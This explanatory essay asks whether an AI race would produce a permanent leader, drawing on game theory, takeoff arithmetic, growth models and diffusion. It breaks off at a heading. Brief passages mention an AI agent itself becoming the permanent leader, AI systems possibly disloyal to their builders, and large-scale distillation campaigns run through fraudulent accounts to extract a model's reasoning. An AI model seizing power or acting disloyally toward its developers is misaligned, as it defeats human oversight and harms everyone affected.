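# Whether an AI race would produce a permanent leader, and what race models assume about rational actors

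## What it means to win an AI race

An AI race is a competition among companies or governments to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and to build it sooner. People who argue for speed often rely on the claim that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will stay ahead permanently. If that is true, a country could lose its position for good by delaying a year; otherwise, the delay would do about as much harm as it would in any other important industry.

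Politicians usually make the claim briefly. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The White House describes "a race to achieve global dominance" on the website of its *AI Action Plan*. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects more examples to argue against them, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement about military AI that "speed wins" and a warning from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that if America falls behind China on AI it will fall behind everywhere.

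None of these statements specifies how long the winner would stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, came closer in 2025. He wrote that if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models for a time. Because AI can help to make smarter AI, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). He thought it unclear whether such a one-sided world would last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026, he asked for slower development but still insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

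The AI race consists of two contests, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists six companies that signed a White House pact on self-regulation in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which develop models, and Nvidia, included mainly as a chipmaker. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, itself a competitor, describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly talented laboratories chasing the frontier, and puts those laboratories at least several months behind. In either contest, the leader is the company, country or bloc that is ahead, and the follower is its nearest rival.

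The race is towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In recent American documents, "superintelligence" can also mean AI in general, because Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

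### Races with and without a finishing line

In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch call a race definite if the first to reach the finish line wins, regardless of who led earlier, and the loser cannot later reverse the result. A marathon is one example. They count settling the Moon as another, because a rival would find it far harder to dislodge a colony than to arrive before it.

Their indefinite race, by contrast, has no clear end. A competitor's position matters at every moment, and a loser can recover. They illustrate it with the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker stops to put on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend. Their historical example is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship faster and more heavily armed than any other, and Germany responded by building its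 own dreadnoughts. Throughout the competition, each country could still respond to the other by building more ships.

People who agree that an AI race has no finishing line still disagree about whether to hurry. Prasad and Welch want the United States to push ahead quickly, because even a short period of weakness might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson think a lead is worth having but does not justify giving up ordinary regulation, because rivals would soon copy it. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finishing line, and in the same paper urges Washington to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

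"Winning" an AI race is hard to define. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could win a lasting victory only by using its advantage to disable its rival permanently. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force submission. They add that politicians who mean this kind of victory should say so.

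Their list omits the possibility that a race with no identifiable finishing line could still have a point of no return, after which the leader pulls away without attacking anybody. The usual candidate is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors across the industry. Arbel and Tokson consider this route and doubt that the returns would be steep enough. If they are wrong, an indefinite race could become a definite one partway through, perhaps before the competitors noticed.

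### Temporary, large and permanent leads

A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from arriving first, and it may be temporary. The size of a lead is separate from how long it lasts. A laboratory's two-year lead is temporary if a competitor catches up by the end of the decade, while a country's six-month lead is permanent if its rival can never close the gap.

A permanent leader is an actor whose lead no rival can close by any available means, for as long as anyone can foresee. Those means include research, sabotage, war and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology to rivals through copying, theft, trade, published work or independent discovery.

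In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a different test, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a superiority, technological or other, large enough for complete world domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that advocates of racing seldom use this term but describe much the same thing: Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage".

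Being much more powerful than a rival is not enough to win in this sense. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to impose the government it wanted, and the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off visitors with stone-age weapons. North Sentinel is a weaker example because, as Mateusz concedes, outsiders have little to gain there. The stronger side also held back some of its force in every case. The examples show that a state with overwhelming means can still fail to get its way when success would require more than it is willing to sacrifice, a limit Bostrom's definition leaves out.

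*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, considers winning through economic growth rather than force. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. For instance, the leader's AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and research, and those improve the AI again. The study contrasts these self-reinforcing advantages with first-mover gains that fade.

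A state could have a permanent lead without a decisive strategic advantage, or the advantage without a permanent lead. A permanent leader might stay ahead for a century but never be able to dominate a rival that keeps a nuclear deterrent. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it, then lose it when others catch up.

Mateusz identifies four claims that the argument for racing depends on: AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, it would be good if the United States were the one to get it, the United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, and racing remains its best option even after China and others react. Most of the public debate concerns the fourth claim and takes the first three for granted. The fourth claim is also a source of confusion, because a country can gain power relative to its rival during a race and still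 end up worse off than if neither had raced.

### What a model of a race contains

Game theory is used to compare how well off each player would be under different alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how rational players' strategic interactions produce outcomes that none of them may have intended.

A model of this kind starts with players, here two countries or two companies. Each player has a set of choices, such as racing or holding back. For every combination of choices the model assigns each player a payoff, a number that stands for how much that player values the result, counting everything the player cares about: money, security, prestige, the survival of its citizens. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor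 gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, if u is a player's payoff, s* its equilibrium choice and t* the equilibrium choices of everyone else, then

u(s*, t*) ≥ u(s, t*) for every other choice s the player could make,

and the same holds for each of the other players. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good for anyone. It is only stable.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning in these models. A rational player has consistent preferences, so if it prefers leading to parity and parity to defeat, it also prefers leading to defeat. Its beliefs follow from its evidence. Given what it believes the other players will do, it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability.

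"Rational" in race models leaves out most of what the word suggests in ordinary speech. Suppose two governments both value being first at 10, holding back at 0 and a disaster at −100. The first puts the catastrophe probability, the chance that building the technology ends in a disaster that ruins every side, at 5 percent. Racing is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to it, so it races. The second puts the probability at 15 percent, which makes racing worth −6.5, so it holds back. Both are rational even though at least one is badly informed, because a wrong estimate based on poor evidence is not a failure of rationality in the model. Rationality doesn't require benevolence either, so a ruler who cares only about humiliating a neighbour can satisfy every condition.

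The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a rational agent as one that should consider how to respond to others who have their own beliefs about what it will do. Suppose country A does better by racing whatever the others do, country B wants to match A, and country C wants to match B. A only has to be rational to choose to race. B can predict A's choice only if it knows that A is rational. To predict B's choice, C must know that B is rational and that B knows A is rational.

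Modellers usually avoid an endless chain of beliefs about other actors' beliefs by assuming common knowledge of rationality: every actor is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on. This is a strong assumption about governments that spy on each other because they do not know what the other is thinking. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025) surveys the branch of the field that studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality affect their choices.

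### Two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B races for the same reason. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Neither side has made a mistake, and understanding each other better would not change the outcome, since A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

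In the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only one number has changed: racing alone now pays 2 instead of 4. If B holds back, A prefers 3 to 2 and holds back too. If B races, A still prefers 1 to 0 and races. Both holding back is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both racing. (There is a third, in which each side in effect tosses a coin.)

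Which outcome the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should hold back only if p is above one half. If a side that holds back while the other races gets −2 instead of 0, the threshold rises to three quarters. Fear of permanent defeat can push a side into racing even when it would much prefer that nobody did.

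Common knowledge of rationality does not solve this. A may hold back because it expects B to, while B races because it expects A to race. Each chooses the best response to what it believes the other will do, but both beliefs are wrong. According to another encyclopedia entry, *Game Theory*, if an outcome is not an equilibrium, some player either chose badly or misperceived the situation. Both tables also assume that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Other models add transparency, which is how quickly one side learns what the other is doing, in particular that it has stopped.

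RAND has applied the prisoner's dilemma to the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI, but whether the actual payoffs fit that model is disputed. As the tables show, the dispute has two parts. The first is whether the winner would stay ahead. That depends on technology, economics and military power, and it affects the payoffs for racing alone and for being left behind. The second is whether rational actors would race for that lead. They might decline to pursue a permanent lead if the attempt was likely enough to ruin them, and they might race hard for a temporary one, as Britain and Germany did with their battleships.

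## The case that the first to arrive stays ahead

For a lead in AI to become permanent, a gap must first open between the leader and its rivals. The leader must then turn that gap into economic or military power, use that power to stop its rivals from catching up, and keep its position indefinitely. People who expect a permanent winner have written mostly about how the gap would open and how much power it would bring.

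### How a few months could become a large gap

The usual form of the argument comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the lag between the best project and the second best. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

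To estimate the lag, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months with the atomic bomb, 60 months with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, and one month with human spaceflight. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Such lags are longer than a takeoff of weeks but shorter than one of decades, so the outcome depends mainly on how fast the takeoff is.

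Some arithmetic shows why speed matters so much. Suppose the follower takes the same path as the leader, six months later. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's, is then

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

The follower's delay is the same in every row. There is no unit for general capability, and a 64-fold lead on some measure doesn't necessarily bring 64 times the power, but the same delay clearly puts the follower at a greater disadvantage when progress is faster.

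Bostrom expected the doubling time to shrink as AI took over the work of improving itself. In his model, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point he calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. In an example he offered only as an illustration, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. By the same equation, a follower six months behind would at that moment have less than four times the capability it had at its own crossover. Bostrom expected growth to slow as the system neared physical limits.

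The leader can stay ahead even if the takeoff is not very short. In another of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover, even though both projects are in takeoff at the same time for six months. Bostrom compared them to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap widening when the first one reaches the top and starts down the other side.

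The size of the leader's advantage at the crossover is less clear. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

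The arithmetic also assumes that the follower does not speed up by copying. If copying cut the lag from six months to one, the ratio in the last row would fall from 64 to 2. Bostrom acknowledged that imitation works against the leader, but he thought a follower might fall too far behind to understand or use the leader's discoveries. The leader might, for example, have moved to machines or methods that the follower doesn't have. Copying could therefore help a close rival much more than a distant one, which would make the early months of a takeoff the follower's best chance to catch up.

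### Leads that need no sudden jump

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to extend the conclusion to the slower case that Christiano doubted. By a soft takeoff he meant roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough to dominate a rival since industrialisation, but not for much of earlier history. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff, and leads of that length are fairly common today. He argued that nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to copy ideas and a whole economy to steal them from, whereas a single company in a soft takeoff might need to guard its ideas for only a few years.

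He later withdrew the central step, writing in his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose projects discover ideas faster the more ideas they already have, and each project keeps its discoveries secret. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows, but its advantage in time stays the same. Similarly, if two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows while the second car stays three seconds behind.

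Suppose the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, which its rivals can read too. Faster public research then speeds up everyone, and the leader's lead gets shorter. For example, a company might have a three-year lead but need a thirty-year lead to dominate its rivals. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, it needs a lead of only three years, but its own lead shrinks to about four months, so it is no closer to dominating them.

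The same correction applies to the table above, which holds the lag at six months while progress accelerates. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, it falls to two weeks when capability doubles every month, and the ratio is still 1.4. A ratio of 64 requires the leader to get its acceleration from discoveries that others can't use.

Kokotajlo still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thought a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead. One reader replied that leaks and spying depend on people, so they might not speed up as much as the research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough. In his revised position, the case for a permanent leader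 depends on how concentrated and secret AI research becomes.

### From better AI to power over rivals

The best-known military version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

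Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of one to three years could be worth about as much as the coalition's lead. Kokotajlo used nearly the same conversion, and the same objection applies here, because the comparison holds only if the follower's weapons don't also improve at the new speed.

He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. The Gulf War showed that an army with a technological lead can destroy one of similar size, though it left Saddam Hussein in power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't directly support his claim about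 nuclear powers.

Aschenbrenner wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a lead of months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He made the claim to explain why he thinks a safety treaty is fanciful. He argued that any two governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realise how much they could lose by being second.

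Some recent statements drop the condition. An article published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the period of monopoly as "near infinity for the winner". The commentator Hunter Ash wrote the same year that "winner takes all, and there is no pause button". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash and disagrees with him about whether countries have to race, but in its model, too, the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent its creation. A footnote openly states this as an assumption, and accepting it means accepting most of the case for a permanent leader.

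In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson looked for a way to win without fighting. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with eight times Britain's output still has eight times Britain's output a century later, provided both grow at the same rate. Davidson argues that AGI would change this because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which are labour, and the labour would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. He represents it with the equation

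Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for everyone.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. By the time the bloc has doubled its output to 120, the others have reached 60. When the bloc has grown tenfold, the others have grown two and a half times, and the bloc's share of world output is 86 percent. After the bloc has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent. Both sides have the same technology throughout, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in starting size.

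The argument also depends on the leader's size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded among itself, it would be the larger bloc and would outgrow the United States. Davidson's argument therefore requires the leader to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73 percent. Multiplying the share itself by eight would give more than 100 percent.) America and its allies together already produce more than half.

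No country makes everything it needs, and if the United States stopped trading with others, it would have to rediscover much of what foreign chip-equipment makers know. Davidson replies that even if everyone's output fell to a third, the American share would still exceed half. He adds that an economy that doubles every year would soon recover. A country in that position could also demand better terms of trade by threatening to stop trading.

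Davidson thinks one company could conceivably do the same, though he considers it unlikely. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI started with $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital the world has now. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, but he later said that faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

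Davidson presents all of this as tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. His equation treats output as one substance that a country can turn into more of itself, which is convenient for a model and generous to the leader. (RAND has built a more detailed model of when such feedback makes a lead last.)

### Stopping rivals from catching up

Diffusion is the objection that troubles Davidson most. The leader has to discover each technology, whereas a follower can buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own models on the outputs of the leader's. Sometimes even an announcement can help followers catch up. When OpenAI unveiled o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer, it published a graph of the improvement, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

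Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. AGI would give the United States an abundance of mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, for example, and the first advanced robots would come off German production lines and build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales, which would hurt the American economy. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort of this kind. He thinks an American-led alliance determined to exclude authoritarian countries is the most likely to attempt it. Another candidate is a small group that had seized power in Washington.

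Others expect leaks to stop. Bostrom argued that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay adds that once AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world, given a head start of years or perhaps months, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. Both arguments depend on the leader's AI systems being loyal, which a laboratory that had hurried to finish first might not be able to count on.

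In its 2026 paper on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic gives one of the most detailed plans for preserving a lead. Its argument starts with chips. It cites an analysis of the plans of Nvidia and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

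In the first of its two scenarios, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and prevents them from training models on the outputs of American ones. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China doesn't match that year's new abilities until 2029 or 2030. Other countries adopt American AI and join the American side. In the second scenario, Washington leaves these routes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are cheap enough to spread through much of the world, and China puts them to use faster at home.

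The second scenario is a problem for the view that a lead sustains itself. The United States has far more chips in both scenarios, but in the second it fails to pull away because China rents, smuggles and copies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If so, keeping the lead requires continual enforcement of limits on that access. Even in the good scenario China is one or two years behind, so the paper supports a valuable lead rather than a permanent one. The lead's value depends on the pace of progress. By the formula above, a 12- to 24-month lag is a capability ratio of 2 to 4 if capability doubles every year, but more than 4,000 if it doubles every month. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published a few weeks later, reported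 that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people.

A leader could also use force. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a leader has reason to use its advantage before rivals catch up. In Bostrom's scenario of a year-long takeoff, the leader has about three months to disable competing projects. He doubted that people would always take such an opportunity, and the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly this way. States seldom risk all their territory for a small chance of gaining much more, and leaders hesitate over drastic acts whose results they can't foresee. But he thought restraint would weaken as the lead grew. A country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, with no deaths and little damage, would have far less reason to avoid conquest.

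Mateusz observes that most advocates of racing advise building powerful AI before the rival does, but do not describe what the winner should do next. His main exception is Amodei, who proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage and then offer a growing circle of countries a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting its strategy. The plan would work only if other governments preferred this offer to an AI programme of their own.

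### Keeping the lead indefinitely

A leader that had outgrown or disarmed everyone else could not rely on growth alone to stay ahead. Davidson points out that a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up.

Davidson suggests that the leader could stay ahead by claiming the resources of the solar system, which its rivals could not reproduce. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed even 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its temporary lead in technology would become a permanent lead in resources. Davidson is less sure that a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly everything, because its rivals would see what was coming and might resist. The proposal also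 assumes that the leader's claim would hold once other countries had equally good technology.

Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence could keep a dictator in power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might rebel. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with obedient robots, watch everyone, and use almost perfect lie detection to find the disloyal. This could remove nearly every historical threat to a dictator's rule. It is a plausible account of how a regime might last, but it only covers a government's hold over its own people. A foreign rival could still overtake a regime that is secure at home.

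Winners may also turn on one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people of whom sixty seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. Davidson raises the same problem for a bloc of countries that outgrows the rest of the world, since part of the bloc could later outgrow the rest of the bloc. He answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that the winner might be one country whose government can prevent a split. Bostrom notes that a single AI agent wouldn't have this problem. In that case, the permanent leader might be the AI and not the country that built it.

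The last of the four steps has the least argument behind it, particularly for the winner that American advocates have in mind. Aschenbrenner describes means of permanent rule that he fears a dictator would use, and he hopes that America will instead leave room for "radically different values". But a democracy that replaces its government every few years can abandon its export controls, share its technology or lose interest in staying ahead. For its lead to be permanent, every later government would have to keep up the effort, or an early one would have to make the decision irreversible.

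## The case that any lead wears away

People who doubt that a lead in AI can last mostly accept that being ahead is useful, but they differ on what would end the lead. Arbel and Tokson mainly emphasize copying. "Knowledge is leaky", they write, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, expects the lead in AI to be split between the United States and China. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, he separates several contests: building the best models, controlling chips and data centres, deciding whose technology and standards the world uses, and putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and military equipment. An advantage in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about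 10 percent, yet China could lead in cheap models and in machines that use them. Kahl calls the most plausible result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", meaning two AI powers with different strengths.

He thought this outcome had become more likely in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. But in November 2026 Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

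Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, makes a narrower objection in *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025). He says he is sceptical only of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. If American laboratories achieve superintelligence, he expects Chinese ones to follow closely. The United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage was decisive immediately. This is a large exception, because believers in a very fast takeoff predict an immediate advantage. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute took up Wang's argument in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. The institute has also published the claim that the winner's monopoly would last almost for ever.

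### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read the leader's published research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. But leaders can stop publishing, and a company that believes it is close to a decisive lead has a strong reason to do so.

Researchers who change jobs take with them much that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that contracts and trade-secret law can protect particular secrets but not a person's general skill. He cites a survey that found 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. These researchers might move to China, but the figure doesn't measure how many do. Wang says many prefer to stay in America, where they may earn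 ten times as much and have better access to chips. But he also recalls Qian Xuesen, a Caltech scientist who built missile systems for Beijing after the United States deported him early in the Cold War.

Some companies give away their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without paying to train it. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to build smaller versions of its R1 model. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. By Abiri's figures, the share of foundation models (large general-purpose ones) that developers released openly rose from 44.4 percent in 2022 to 65.7 percent in 2023. Those percentages count every model equally, so they don't show how many of the best ones were open. An open release also provides only a finished model, and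 a follower still needs chips, data and skill to build the next one.

A follower can also learn from a model whose weights it doesn't have. In distillation, developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" to produce similar answers. The student acquires some of the teacher's skills without the costly trial and error that produced them. In one project described in AsiaOne's Reuters story, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Another Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), reports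 that Chinese military researchers have also used distillation.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes better training material than the answer alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A later accusation against Alibaba brought the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

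People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. SCSP accepts that the narrowing gap doesn't prove distillation is the cause. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, uses its findings to argue for tighter chip controls, saying that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

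Theft could close a large gap much faster. Stolen weights give the thief the whole model rather than the imperfect imitation that distillation produces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that companies with current levels of security cannot prevent governments from stealing their models. Arbel and Tokson add that a private company's networked data centre is a softer target than a classified nuclear facility. In 2023 an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI work. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and would not learn from the weights alone how to train a better one.

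The last route is independent discovery, which is easier once somebody has shown that a thing can be done. Davidson's example was OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024. OpenAI had revealed little about how it built o1, but DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

A leader can close some of these routes by keeping its best models to itself, so that rivals can't distil them or take encouragement from their release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on when competing firms would agree to slow down, includes a delay between building a model and deploying it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond. But the firm earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and spies and departing employees may still reveal it.

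### How far copying can take a follower

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, represents diffusion with a simple equation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026),

follower's speed = follower's own research + δ × gap,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. In his illustrative calibration δ is about 0.11, the follower starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows.

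If the leader keeps improving, copying may never close the gap. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. When the gap reaches 80 points, copying adds 8 points a month, so the follower improves as fast as the leader and stays eight months behind. To draw level, it would have to gain as much from its own research as the leader does.

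Copying limits how large a lead can become, but a limited lead can still be permanent. For the lead to disappear, the follower must also become a good innovator or the leader must slow down. In Arbel and Tokson's own example, OpenAI did not overtake Google by copying alone.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that engineers learn by practice. They argue that AI spreads more easily, through papers, online access and recruitment. But the best AI runs on chips made with this lithography, so a leader could lose its secrets and still keep its advantage in computing power.

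Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. Abiri also stresses efficiency, noting that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 but only $450,000 by 2022. These savings let a follower cheaply match the leader's older models, but the leader can use the same savings to build better ones. Having plenty of chips also becomes more useful when models improve by computing for longer.

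### First movers in business

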